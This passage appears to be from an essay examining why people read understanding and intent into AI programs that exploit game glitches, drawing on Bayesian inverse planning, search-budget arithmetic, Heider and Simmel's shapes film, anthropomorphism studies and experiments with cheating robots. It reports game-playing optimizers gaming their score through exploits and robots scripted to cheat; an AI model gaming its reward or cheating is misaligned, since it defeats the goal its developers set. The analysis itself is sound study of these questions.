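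Exploits mislead people partly because there are good reasons for them. In Qbert, for example, it makes sense to jump off the pyramid when an enemy is about to follow. A viewer who works this out has learned something true about the game, and may naturally assume that the program worked it out too.

Dennett doesn't think this settles what a system understands. He says people commonly credit clever animals with too much comprehension and then, in reaction, with too little. He also concedes that the claim that a system has no comprehension at all "sounds less and less persuasive" as its competence grows. He thinks comprehension comes in degrees and is made of parts that comprehend nothing. Natural selection is blind, and it produced people, so a blind origin doesn't prove that a system lacks understanding. But because a blind process can produce a clever design, the design alone isn't enough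 to prove that the system understands anything.

### Working backwards from a route to a goal

Psychologists have turned the intentional stance into a mathematical model. Planning starts with a goal and produces actions, so an observer who wants to know the goal has to work backwards. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that people do this with Bayes' rule:

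P(Goal | Actions, Environment) ∝ P(Actions | Goal, Environment) × P(Goal | Environment)

The left side is the probability of a goal after the observer has seen the actions. The first factor on the right is how probable those actions would be if the agent had that goal, and the second is how probable the goal seemed beforehand. The observer multiplies the two for every possible goal and scales the products to add up to 1.

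The first factor contains the assumption of rationality. In the model, the agent incurs a penalty for every step until it reaches its goal, so it prefers short routes but sometimes makes mistakes. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × value). An action has a higher value if the expected remaining penalty is lower, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 2, the best fit for one version of the model in the first experiment, a step with a penalty one unit larger than that of the best available step is e^−2, or about 0.14, times as probable. Five such steps in a row are e^−10, or about 1/22,000, times as probable as five best steps, so a long detour is very hard to explain as a series of mistakes.

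In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a maze of 17 by 9 squares towards one of three marked goals. Sometimes the wall in the middle had a gap. If the dot still went around the wall, viewers became less inclined to believe it was heading for a goal it could have reached faster through the gap. In the third experiment, 23 people watched dots move to a marked goal, in some conditions with a detour through an unmarked spot, and then rated which of two routes a dot would take from a new starting point. The larger the detour, and the more starting points it was repeated from, the more viewers expected the dot to go through that spot again. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with the predictions of a version of the model that allows for such intermediate goals, and −0.03 with those of a version that has only a fixed final goal.

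So people reason well about routes, provided that the thing moving is an agent. Participants in these experiments didn't have to work out whether it was one, because the researchers told them that they were watching members of an intelligent alien species. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe ongoing work on a model that would also consider whether a moving thing is an agent. Their current model also assumes that the agent can see the entire maze, so its beliefs are always correct and the observer has to infer only its goal. Someone who interprets an exploit the same way assumes from the start that the program knows the game, including the glitch.

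A planner that takes an odd route to a hidden prize must have known or suspected that the prize was there, because it chose the route to reach the prize. An optimizer can first take the route by accident. If that attempt scores well, the optimizer makes similar attempts more likely. The final behaviour is a detour that looks purposeful and ends at a prize, so an observer who applies the formula will be strongly inclined to infer a goal. The formula accounts for how improbable the route would be for a single agent, but not for the number of discarded attempts.

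### Counting the attempts

Bayes' rule can take the discarded attempts into account if the observer knows about them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program uses an exploit, and either the program understands the game well enough to work the exploit out or blind search found it by chance. Before seeing the exploit, the observer gives understanding a probability of 0.1. A program that understands the game finds the exploit with probability 0.2, since even a good analyst can miss a loophole. A single blind try finds it with probability 1 in 200,000.

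An observer who watches one video and counts one try will calculate:

P(understanding | exploit) = (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.000005) ≈ 0.9998

Now suppose that there were really 800,000 tries, about as many games as Chrabaszcz and colleagues' optimizer plays in a thousand cycles. The chance that at least one blind try succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.000005)^800,000, or about 0.98. The same calculation then gives:

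P(understanding | exploit) = (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.98) ≈ 0.02

The video is the same in both cases. The observer goes from near certainty to 2 percent just by learning the search budget.

| Tries counted | Chance that blind search finds the exploit | Probability of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005% | 99.98% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 82% |
| 4,500 | 2.2% | 50% |
| 45,000 | 20% | 10% |
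| 800,000 | 98% | 2% |

At about 45,000 tries, blind search is as likely to find the exploit as a program that understands the game, so the observer's estimate that the program understands returns to the original 10 percent. With more tries it falls further, but only because the example keeps the understanding program's chance of finding the exploit fixed at 0.2. If that program had also practised for 800,000 games and almost always found the exploit, the estimate would again be about 10 percent. A large number of tries therefore removes the exploit as evidence for or against understanding, and the observer has to rely on whatever else is known about the program.

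The example also assumes that every try is independent, while real optimizers build on earlier tries, which can make them much faster. Suppose an exploit takes ten particular moves in a row, with four moves to choose from each time. A blind guess at the whole sequence has a 1 in 4^10 (1,048,576) chance of success. If the score rises after each correct move, a search that settles one move at a time needs at most 40 tries. But building on earlier tries can also trap a search in variations on a mediocre strategy. Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw both of the algorithms they compared get stuck this way for long periods. The observer needs to know the chance that this optimizer, with this scoring rule, would reach the exploit within its budget. The number of tries is a rough guide to that chance, and repeating the whole search a few times would give a better one.

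People often add a second round of selection by choosing which run to show. Suppose each run makes 10,000 blind tries and has about a 5 percent chance of finding the exploit. An observer who sees one successful run and knows its length will put the probability that it involved understanding at 31 percent. If the laboratory made 30 such runs and showed only the best, the correct figure is about 12 percent, barely above the observer's starting estimate. This is because 30 blind runs have a 78 percent chance of producing at least one success, while 30 runs with understanding would almost certainly produce one. Picking the best game played by one finished network has a similar effect. To show the Qbert bug on video, researchers need only one of the 8 good games out of 30.

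With a small budget, the exploit becomes strong evidence again. If a program uses an obscure exploit on its first attempt at an unfamiliar game, blind search in that game is a very poor explanation. But the budget has to include any practice before the observer started watching, and for a language model some of the search may have happened during training. If the observer had initially thought that unseen practice of the trick and understanding of the game were equally likely, and either would produce the exploit equally often, the 99.98 percent would drop to about 50.

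Students of animal behaviour also have to decide whether apparently clever acts show intelligence. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, quotes Dennett's answer, which is to collect many such acts. One might be luck or the result of "hitherto undetected" training, but as the number of acts grows, luck or training becomes the more extravagant hypothesis.

### Is effective search a kind of intelligence?

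One could object that this draws too sharp a line between search and intelligence. If a procedure reliably finds things its makers never thought of, perhaps we should call it intelligent even if it is blind. Braitenberg was willing to do so. According to a reader's review on Slashdot, he called chance a "source of intelligence" and thought it far stronger than any engineer's mind.

Some well-known definitions point the same way. In 2007, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined universal intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave a formula for it:

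Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

V(π, μ) is the total reward that an agent π can expect in the environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment, so simple environments count for more. The formula has no term for understanding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, measures optimization power by the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. The score, in bits, is the number of times the full set of outcomes must be halved to get down to that share, so an outcome in the top 1 in 200,000 scores about 17.6 bits. The biologist Michael Levin treats agency as a matter of degree and finds it in cells and tissues as well as in animals with brains. He looks for the ability to reach the same end by different means.

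One exploit doesn't establish general intelligence under any of the three definitions. An exploit in one game affects one term in Legg and Hutter's sum. V also counts rewards from the beginning, so a system that fails hundreds of thousands of times before it succeeds tends to score worse than one that succeeds early. Yudkowsky's measure gives 17.6 bits to both a single inspired attempt and the best of 200,000 blind ones, but his definition of intelligence as *efficient* optimization *across domains* distinguishes them. Levin's criterion requires watching what happens when something blocks the usual path, which a clip of one successful path doesn't show.

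Bennett makes the demand for generality more exact. In his view, we may explain behaviour by thoughts and wants only if one such explanation covers a range of cases that no single mechanical explanation covers. He imagines a chameleon catching a fly with its tongue. If one simple mechanism turned out to link the fly's position to the tongue's movement, a thoughtful person who had said that the chameleon wanted the fly and thought this was the way to get it would say, "Oh, so that's all it was!" An animal that gets food by digging, climbing or keeping still, in response to many kinds of sights, smells and sounds, is a better candidate for an explanation by thoughts and wants. The common feature of its actions is that the animal had evidence that they would lead to food.

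Bennett accepts that many cases fall in between. The boat belongs near the chameleon unless someone shows that it finds other ways to score when it can't use the lagoon. He also insists that what matters is whether a single mechanism exists, even if nobody has found it yet. So a viewer can't conclude that the boat's program has thoughts just because they can't imagine how it works.

Generality doesn't fully answer the objection, because optimizers are often more general than what they produce. The evolution strategy that trained the Qbert network can run on any game that has a score, and natural selection has solved an enormous range of problems. For anyone defending a test against exploits, it may hardly matter whether a blind search or a brilliant mind finds them. Still, the evolution strategy had to start from random parameters and repeat its long search for each new game. And any credit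 it deserves doesn't automatically extend to the finished network, just as someone can call natural selection intelligent without thinking that the cuckoo chick is. People who see an exploit usually praise the finished program, which may be able to play only one game.

Search and understanding are also hard to separate in human and animal minds. Bennett suspects that imaginary trial and error helps animals solve new problems, and he finds that impressive too. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* criticises Dennett for contrasting a termite castle, which no termite planned, with Antoni Gaudí's similar-looking church in Barcelona, which Dennett says Gaudí thought out in advance. The article objects that Dennett denies foresight to the designer of natural things but grants it to human designers.

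If human invention involves a lot of trial and error, it matters where the trials take place. A person who tries out moves in imagination needs a model of the game, and can reuse that model when the game changes. An optimizer that runs its trials in the game itself can produce a network that plays well without such a model, so the network has no model to reuse when someone moves the targets.

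## Experiments on seeing minds in moving shapes and unpredictable machines

Baker and colleagues told the people in their maze experiments that the dots were intelligent aliens, so their results can't show whether viewers would have seen agents without the hint. An older experiment, reported in Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), is more informative. Students watched a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, move around a rectangle with a section that opens like a door.

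### Two triangles and a disc

In the film, the two triangles bump into each other several times while the disc enters the rectangle. The large triangle goes in too, and the disc moves from corner to corner until the small triangle opens the door and the disc comes out. The large triangle stays shut inside for a while, then comes out and moves twice around the rectangle behind the other two. The other two leave the screen, and the large triangle knocks down the rectangle's walls. This is hard to describe without suggesting a plot. Heider and Simmel used words like "fight" and "chases" because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated.

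The first group, 34 undergraduate women, watched the film twice and wrote down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described living beings, nearly always people, though two saw birds. Nineteen wrote a connected story. In one, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she turns up with another man, and the two men fight.

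Nobody had suggested to this group that the shapes were alive, so the wording of the task can't easily explain the result. Heider and Simmel did tell the second group, of 36 women, to interpret the movements as the actions of persons, and then asked questions such as "What kind of a person is the big triangle?" and "Why did the two triangles fight?" All but one described the large triangle with words like "aggressive", "mean" or "bully", and half explained the fight as two men fighting over a woman. These answers show how much the viewers' stories had in common, but they are poor evidence that people think of persons spontaneously, because Heider and Simmel had already described the shapes as persons and the triangles as fighting.

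A third group of 44 watched the film in reverse, with the same hint about persons. All but two again described human actions, but their stories varied far more. One viewer saw a prisoner escaping execution, another a couple arguing over a child. Heider and Simmel thought the reversed film had no definite organization, yet each interpretation formed a unified whole. Videos of exploits are similar. Reporters found a story in the boat's turns in the lagoon, although nobody had arranged them to tell one.

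According to *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, many researchers were still using the original black-and-white film 75 years later. Some of their results may therefore reflect the particular way its shapes move.

### What makes a shape look alive

Heider and Simmel thought viewers' impressions depended partly on whether a thing moved by itself. Whenever the door moved, one of the shapes was touching it, and the contact alone didn't show which was pushing the other. Viewers always saw the shape as moving the door, whether the film ran forwards or backwards, presumably because they had seen the shapes move alone but never the door. Heider and Simmel expected viewers to see the door as moving the triangle if the door moved alone and the triangle never did, but they didn't make a film to test this.

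A thing also looks alive if it moves before anything touches it. Scientific American's *Animating anthropomorphism* compares two short animations. In the first, a red circle hits a green circle, which then moves off as a billiard ball would. In the second, the green circle moves off just before the red one arrives. The animations look almost identical, but in the second the red circle seems to want to catch the green one, which seems to want to get away.

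Chasing is more ambiguous, because when one thing moves behind another, the one behind may be chasing or the one in front may be leading. In Heider and Simmel's example of two animals running through high grass, a dog behind a rabbit is chasing it, but a small rabbit behind a big one is following. Nearly everyone who saw the film forwards thought the large triangle was chasing the others, since it had already won the fight. In reverse, only nine viewers clearly treated one side as the cause of this scene. Four had the small shapes chasing the large triangle, and five had the large triangle leading them. People fitted the movement to the character they had already given the triangle. A viewer who thought it was a coward saw it being chased, while one who took it for a good businessman saw it showing the others a house.

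Even infants seem to care whether a moving object takes a sensible route. Datteri describes a 1995 experiment by Gergely and colleagues, who showed 12-month-olds a ball travelling to a goal along a curve. One group saw the ball go around an obstacle, while the other saw the obstacle behind the ball, where it made no detour necessary. Both groups then watched the ball take either the curve or a straight line with no obstacle in its way. Infants who had seen the ball avoid an obstacle were more surprised by the curve than by the straight line, even though they had watched the ball follow that curve before, apparently because they expected it to take the shortest available route.

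Gergely and colleagues concluded that infants take the intentional stance by the end of their first year, and Datteri accepts this description. But the infants needed only to expect the ball to move efficiently towards a goal, which they could do without attributing beliefs to it.

A program that finds exploits provides several of these cues. In Qbert, the character jumps off the pyramid as the enemy closes in, much like the green circle that leaves just in time. The boat turns without anything pushing it and reaches the targets as they reappear. Its route makes no sense for a race, but it looks efficient to anyone who knows that the targets earn points. After learning this from the caption, a viewer watching the same video may see the program as purposeful rather than broken.

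Movement can't be the whole explanation. Karl Sims's tall creatures fell over much as any tall object does, and Krcah's top-heavy poles were hardly more lifelike, but Lehman and colleagues still called the poles a cheat. Many people also read about exploits without seeing any movement.

### Three reasons to see a mind

In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) propose three factors to explain why people anthropomorphize some things at some times and not others. The first, "elicited agent knowledge", is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and how well it seems to apply. A humanlike face or way of moving brings it to mind, and people also fall back on it when they know little else about a thing. The second, "effectance motivation", is the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. The third, "sociality motivation", is the wish for company, which may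 be why lonely people are more inclined to see human qualities in pets and gadgets.

Someone who hears about the boat probably knows a lot about people who exploit loopholes and very little about reinforcement learning. They also have the boat's behavior to explain. The wish for company seems less relevant to a boat, though it may matter more with a chatbot. Waytz and Young (2014), in *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, proposed that the wish to predict directs attention to a thing's agency, such as its ability to plan, while the wish for company directs attention to what it feels. If so, a puzzled viewer would wonder what the boat is trying to do before wondering whether the fire hurts it. Waytz and Young acknowledge, however, that people who attribute one of these qualities to a thing usually attribute the other too.

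Other theorists, especially those who study religion, have proposed that humans evolved an oversensitive "agency detector" because mistaking the wind for a predator is less dangerous than the opposite mistake. Whether such a mechanism exists is contested. Heider and Simmel's results are compatible with it, but they are equally compatible with viewers using their knowledge of other people because it came to mind easily. The first group's stories also never had the door moving the shapes, so these viewers weren't seeing agents in everything that moved.

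### When machines are hard to predict

*Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) used six studies to test the link between anthropomorphism and the wish to predict, which until then had little direct experimental support. The researchers first asked 49 students how often their computers malfunctioned and how much the computers seemed to "have a mind of their own", and the answers correlated at 0.52. Another 63 students rated whether their computers seemed to have beliefs and desires, and these ratings correlated with malfunctions at 0.34.

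The wording may have inflated the first figure. Saying that a computer has a mind of its own can simply mean that it doesn't do what its owner wants, so the students may have reported the same problem twice. The question about beliefs and desires is less open to this objection. But neither survey can show that malfunctions cause people to see a mind, so Waytz and colleagues ran experiments.

In the next study, 32 people read about 30 gadgets. One was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. In the predictable version, the owner can program Clocky to either run away or jump on top of them when they press snooze. In the unpredictable version, Clocky does one or the other. Each gadget was predictable for some participants and unpredictable for others, so differences between the gadgets can't explain the result. Participants rated how much each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions,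 free will, consciousness and emotions, and were told to take the questions literally. They rated the unpredictable gadgets higher, but the predictable version also let the owner choose what the gadget did, so predictability wasn't the only difference.

In another study, 55 visitors to a Chicago museum each asked ten yes-or-no questions of what they believed was the operating system of a robot called Asimo. The answers came in random order. Some visitors got five yeses and five noes, while others got the same answer eight times out of ten. Another 63 people watched six videos of a different robot, each of which stopped before the robot finished its action. Some had to predict which of two endings would follow and were paid a dollar for each correct answer. Everyone saw the same behaviour, but those paid to predict it correctly attributed more of a mind to the robot.

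| Study | People | Scale | Mind rating when the machine was unpredictable, or when people had to predict it | Mind rating otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written descriptions of gadgets | 32 | 1–7 | 2.02 | 1.69 |
| Similar gadgets, rated in a brain scanner | 23 | 1–5 | 2.73 | 1.58 |
| Answers from Asimo | 55 | 1–5 | 1.87 | 1.57 (mostly yes), 1.26 (mostly no) |
| Paid predictions about a robot | 63 | 1–7 | 2.20 | 1.65 |

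On all these scales, 1 means "not at all". Outside the scanner study, even the higher averages lie in the bottom quarter of the scale. People mostly denied that the machines had minds, and were slightly less firm when a machine was unpredictable or when they had a reason to predict it. The scanner study found by far the largest difference, but its only question was whether a gadget had "a mind of its own". In the museum study, ratings for the unpredictable Asimo were clearly higher only than those for the Asimo that mostly answered no. The difference from the one that mostly answered yes could easily be due to chance.

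In the last study, Waytz and colleagues showed 42 people videos of a puppy, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes, and asked them to describe two of the four as if these had human qualities and the other two objectively. Participants then felt slightly more able to understand and predict the humanized ones, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The study measured this feeling but didn't check whether anyone's predictions were right. Describing the boat as wanting something may give people the same sense of understanding without helping them predict what it will do if someone moves the targets.

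A surprising exploit resembles these cases because the program does something nobody expected, and often even its makers can't explain it, as with Qbert's blinking platforms. People who work on AI also resemble the participants whom Waytz and colleagues paid to predict a robot's behavior, since predicting such systems is part of their job. Expertise may therefore give them more reason to attribute a mind to a program, though it also gives them better alternative explanations.

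Unlike the gadgets, which were unpredictable every time, an exploit may surprise people only once. After watching the boat for a minute, anyone can tell where it will go next. If people see a mind in the boat because they want to predict its movements, the impression should fade with familiarity. Waytz and colleagues took their experimental ratings in single sessions, so they didn't test whether it does.

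### Whether people mean it

Waytz and colleagues cite a survey in which 79 percent of people said they scold their computers and 73 percent said they curse them. Presumably few of them thought the computer understood. Datteri draws on a distinction between the mental states people attribute to a robot and those they actually believe it has. He discusses the InStance test, a questionnaire with 34 scenarios about the humanoid robot iCub. In one, a girl points at a ball and iCub gives it to her. Participants move a slider between "iCub understood that the girl wants the ball" and "iCub tracked the girl's hand movements".

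Someone might choose the first description as convenient shorthand, or avoid it for fear of looking naive. Datteri argues that the second description also has mental content, because tracking a hand suggests that the robot has some internal representation of it. The test can show which description people prefer but not what they believe about the robot.

Waytz and colleagues used brain scans partly to test whether their participants were speaking metaphorically. When participants rated the unpredictable gadgets, activity increased in a part of the prefrontal cortex that people use when thinking about other people's minds. Waytz and colleagues acknowledge that this region also responds to rewards and prediction errors, so its activity alone doesn't reveal what a person is thinking. They gave more weight to the network of regions active alongside it, but still concluded only that seeing a mind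 in a machine "may not be mere metaphor".

In a later experiment, Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues (2020), in *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, had 24 students play rock, paper, scissors in a scanner. The students believed that they had four opponents:

- a professional player
- a person following a script
- an intelligent program that analysed their strategy
- a program following a script

In fact, a single program made random moves throughout. None of the students doubted the story when the researchers questioned them afterwards. Brain regions associated with thinking about minds were more active when the students believed their opponent was playing strategically, whether they thought it was a person or a program. Only their beliefs about the opponent could account for this difference. So people's reaction to an exploit may depend heavily on what they have heard about the program before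 they see it act.

These results make it unlikely that talk of minds is only a figure of speech, but they don't show that the students thought the program had a mind in any rich sense. A chess player can think about what a computer is planning without believing it is conscious. An earlier study with the same game also had a different result. Datteri reports that Chaminade and colleagues (2012) told participants a humanoid robot was intelligent and had a strategy for winning, but two of the main brain regions for thinking about minds still responded only to the human opponent.

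### A mind without much ability

People can see a mind in something and still think it stupid. Three of Heider and Simmel's viewers called the large triangle dumb or easily confused, probably because the other two shapes had locked it in. Thirteen called the small triangle clever, sly or something similar. This fits Datteri's argument that people can attribute beliefs and desires without assuming rationality. Similarly, a viewer can think the boat wants points and is stupid for setting itself on fire.

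In the ratings that Waytz and colleagues collected, attributed mind had no consistent relation to perceived ability either. Participants attributed more mind to the unpredictable gadgets but rated them less efficient, at 3.34 out of 7 compared with 4.11 for the predictable ones. Asimo's efficiency ratings didn't differ reliably between conditions. Participants paid to predict the other robot rated it more efficient than the rest did, at 5.00 compared with 4.38, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

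In a recent study of an AI translator, ratings of agency and intelligence did follow the same pattern. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 people texts alongside versions supposedly produced by a system called TransLingo, which had no face, voice or named character. Some saw easy-to-read versions generated by a language model, and others saw versions the researchers had revised to keep more of the original. For simple stories, participants rated the more faithful versions higher in quality and the system behind them as more intelligent and more able to understand and plan. For difficult literary and philosophical prose, the ratings didn't differ reliably, even though the faithful versions again kept more of the original.

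These participants apparently drew conclusions about the system from its output only when they could judge that output well. They also credited the system with revisions that people had made, much as someone who watches the finished boat may credit it with what the training did. The link between intelligence and agency is harder to interpret because Mao and colleagues define perceived intelligence as appearing efficient and useful but also goal-directed and autonomous. It is therefore hard to tell whether people who see more ability also see more of a mind, or whether the two sets of questions overlap.

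*Love Me or Fear Me?* (Huang and Ma, 2025) instead examined how willing people were to interact with a humanoid robot. In an experiment with 100 people, the robot's humanlike appearance and humanlike behaviour had contrasting effects on that willingness. Neither willingness to interact nor a rating of free will or consciousness indicates how capable people think a machine is. Even the participants who rated TransLingo's intelligence had only seen it translate, and we can't tell from their ratings whether they expected it to be able to do anything else.

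## Experiments with robots that cheat

People often call an exploit cheating, as some of the Qbert coverage did. Researchers have tested how people react to a machine that cheats, usually a robot playing a simple game. These experiments resemble exploits more closely than those with moving shapes or unpredictable gadgets, because the machine wins by breaking the rules.

### Rock, paper, scissors

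The basic design comes from a 2010 experiment by Short and colleagues, in Brian Scassellati's robotics group at Yale University. *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment, in which participants played rock, paper, scissors against a robot. Some played against a robot that was always fair. Others played against one that sometimes announced that it had won when it had lost, or one that sometimes changed its gesture in order to win. People spoke more to the cheating robots, and attributed more agency to the one that changed its gesture than to the one that made false announcements. Short's team concluded that cheating implied a desire to win.

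Esposito, Rossi and colleagues report in *RoboLeaks* that players judged cheating by action to be deliberate and verbal cheating to be unintentional. This makes sense, since a robot that calls a loss a win may have misread the hands. It is harder to see a mistake when the robot shows rock, the player shows paper, and the robot then changes its hand to scissors.

In 2015, Litoiu and colleagues, from the same group, had the robot cheat to win, to lose, to tie when it had been winning, or to tie when it had been losing. Players were more likely to see the robot as an agent when it cheated to win than in any other condition. According to the Yale researchers' project report on the website Grantome, changing a winning gesture to a losing one did not make people see the robot as an agent. Unpredictability alone therefore can't explain the effect, because cheating to lose is at least as surprising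 as cheating to win.

Yasuda and colleagues then tested whether other bad behaviour would work as well as cheating. They had 80 people, with an average age of 23, each play 30 rounds against NAO, a humanoid robot that a researcher controlled from outside the room. NAO played normally for ten rounds. During the next ten, it did something unusual the first two times it lost, depending on the group:

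- Cheating: it changed its gesture to the winning one and said, "Yes, I win!"
- Cursing: it swore and admitted that the player had won.
- Insulting: it admitted that the player had won, but added, "you still suck at this game."
- Control: it said that it needed to stretch its hand, and opened and closed it.

The last ten rounds were normal again. All three kinds of bad behaviour produced emotional reactions far more often than the stretching did. Cursing and insults amused more players, while cheating left more of them angry, confused or surprised.

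Players also talked more when the robot cheated. On average, players in that group spoke 35.5 percent of their words in the two rounds in which it cheated. The control group spoke 6.5 percent of theirs in the two rounds with the stretching, almost exactly the share expected if they had talked equally in all 30 rounds. The figures were 10.1 percent for cursing and 15.1 percent for insults, though the difference between insults and cheating could be due to chance.

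Yasuda and colleagues count words because they consider talking to a robot a sign that people see it as an agent. But when the robot claims a round that the player has just won, the player has something to dispute. Waytz and colleagues cite a survey in which most people said they scold their computers, so someone can argue with a machine without thinking that it understands.

After the game, players answered open questions about the robot, and two coders judged whether the answers treated it as an agent. Only the cheating robot scored significantly higher than the control robot on this measure, and the same was true for attributions of beliefs, intentions and desires. But the cheating robot did not score significantly higher than the cursing or insulting robots, which both scored somewhat higher than the control. The experiment therefore shows that cheating makes people more likely to describe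 a robot as an agent, but not that it does so more than rudeness. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

The coding of players' answers may also have favoured cheating. One player wrote that the robot "rigged the game in his own favor", and the coders counted such answers as attributing beliefs, intentions or desires. Cheating is difficult to describe in ordinary English without a word like "rigged" or "tricked", which implies a plan, whereas "the robot swore" doesn't. Heider and Simmel had a similar problem describing their film without suggesting a plot.

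### Does cheating make a robot look clever?

Yasuda and colleagues also had players rate how knowledgeable the robot was, and cheating did not reliably raise this rating. Only the insulting robot scored significantly higher than the control, and only barely. The researchers suggest that this robot implied it was more skilled than the players when it told them they were bad at the game.

Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014), in *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, asked about intelligence directly. They showed 179 people online two videos of Battleship, a board game in which players call out shots at ships they can't see. For 87 viewers, a player called Kevin was a human, and for the other 92 he was a NAO robot. Kevin played honestly in one video. In the other, he moved a ship out of the line of fire and called the shot a miss, although the rules that viewers had read forbade moving ships. He won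 both games. Viewers then rated him on scales from 1 to 7, with these average results:

| Rating | Honest human | Cheating human | Honest robot | Cheating robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 4.68 | 4.48 | 4.95 | 5.22 |
| Intentionality | 5.02 | 5.81 | 4.91 | 5.29 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.38 | 1.88 | 5.63 | 2.36 |

Cheating made the robot seem slightly more intelligent and the human slightly less. These changes nearly cancelled out, so cheating had no significant overall effect on rated intelligence, but the two changes differed significantly from each other. Ullman and colleagues don't report a separate test of the robot's rise of 0.27 points. If ratings varied about equally in the two groups, their figures imply that the rise was about two standard errors, which is borderline significant.

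The Yale group's report on Grantome overstates this result. It lists as one of its three main results that cheating by robots enhances our assessment of their "intelligence and capability", but it doesn't mention how small the rise was, and Ullman and colleagues did not measure capability separately. Their intelligence score combined ratings of "intelligence" and "cleverness", and someone can call a trick clever without expecting the robot that used it to be good at anything else.

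Viewers also rated the robot as more intelligent than the human overall (5.09 on average, compared with 4.58). They probably didn't think NAO was smarter than an adult. Ullman and colleagues suggest that people compared each player with a typical member of its own kind, so a rating of 5.22 may mean "clever for a robot". Viewers also heard that the robot kept track of the shots in its memory, while the humans used a sheet of paper, which may have raised the robot's rating whether or not it cheated.

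Cheating had a much larger effect on trust, which fell by more than three points for both players. *The Impact of Social Norm Violations on Participants' Perception* (Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) also found that people who competed in a scavenger hunt with a robot trusted it less and enjoyed the game less if the robot cheated and made loud noises.

In a 2019 experiment, people played against robot and human cheats instead of watching them on video. As in the earlier results, players engaged a lot with the cheating robot and reacted to it with hostility. They did not react this way to the human, perhaps because it is more awkward to accuse a person to their face. Yet they rated the robot as less competent and less of an agent than the human, unlike the Battleship viewers, who thought the robot more intelligent. A strong reaction to a cheating robot therefore doesn't mean that people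 consider it the equal of a human cheat.

In another experiment, a robot that people accused of cheating seemed less competent as a result. For *Scammed By Robots*, Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel had 48 people bet chocolate coins on the position of a card. Two robots that looked like desk lamps took part. One appeared to shuffle the cards and played against the participant, while the other recommended a card by pressing a button. For half the participants, the advice was right in all ten rounds. For the others, it was wrong only in the last round, which was double or nothing. The two robots then turned towards each other and made the gesture they used for winning.

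Of the 24 people who got the wrong advice, 18 talked about the robots' intentions in interviews. Sixteen of them said the robots had worked together to deceive them, and only two called the advice a mistake. None of those who got only good advice brought up the robots' intentions. But the people who felt cheated rated the advisor as less competent than the others did.

Heimann Saadon and colleagues suspect that a sense of betrayal kept people from giving the robot credit for anything. That could explain the difference from the Battleship videos, whose viewers had nothing at stake. A simpler explanation is that the advisor's job was to give good advice, and it failed when the most coins were at stake.

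### Why cheating has this effect

Litoiu and colleagues took their results as evidence of a "cheating detector". On this theory, humans evolved to notice cheats quickly because this protected them from exploitation, and they see an agent in anything that sets off the detector. This would explain why a robot that lost a match on purpose did not have the same effect.

Ordinary reasoning about goals could also explain it. In Baker and colleagues' model, an observer asks how probable an action would be if the agent had a particular goal. A player who wanted to win, even by cheating, would change rock to scissors against paper. A faulty hand that switched at random to one of the other two gestures would turn a loss into a win only half the time, and it would also switch when the robot wasn't losing. Giving up a win serves no obvious goal, so people can more easily attribute it to a fault.

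Yasuda and colleagues also discuss the possibility that people blame bad outcomes on an outside agent. Of the four kinds of cheating that Litoiu and colleagues tested, only cheating to win turned the player's win into a loss, so their result fits this theory equally well. The lamp experiment gives it some support, because the advisor broke no rule of the game and most people who lost their coins still saw a plot, though the robots' celebration probably encouraged them. The theory explains the Battleship videos less well, because the viewers lost nothing when Kevin cheated and still rated his behaviour as more intentional.

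A broader theory is that breaking any social norm is a sign of choice, and therefore of a mind. Uttich and Lombrozo (2010), in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions*, explain why this might be a sensible inference. A speaker who wears a black gown at a graduation ceremony is following custom, so we learn little about the speaker from the gown. Someone who wears the same gown in a café must have a reason strong enough to outweigh the usual reasons for dressing normally.

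Uttich and Lombrozo tested this with 300 students, each of whom read one of several short stories. In one story, the chairman of a company starts a programme that has a 25 percent chance of harming the environment, and the harm occurs. The industry standard permits risks below 45 percent in one version of the story, and only risks below 5 percent in the other. Across the stories, students found it more appropriate to say that a character had caused a side effect intentionally if the character had broken a standard. The same was true when the standard was a harmless convention about the colour of a product, so people can read more intention into an act without thinking that it is wrong.

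In a later experiment, 156 students predicted what such characters would do next. They expected a chairman who had harmed the environment to be more likely than one who had helped it to harm it again and to violate ethical standards in general. They had inferred a broader trait from one act, though the difference was less clear in a similar story about a doctor.

All these characters were human, and the theory fits robots less well. In Yasuda and colleagues' experiment, the robots that cursed and insulted people broke norms but did not score significantly higher than the control. In *Beyond Programming*, McCurry, Harrison and colleagues (2019) showed people videos of a robot following norms and breaking them. The researchers were surprised that viewers were at least as ready to attribute mental states to the robot when it followed the norms as when it broke them. Perhaps people don't expect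 a robot to know human customs, so one that follows them looks thoughtful.

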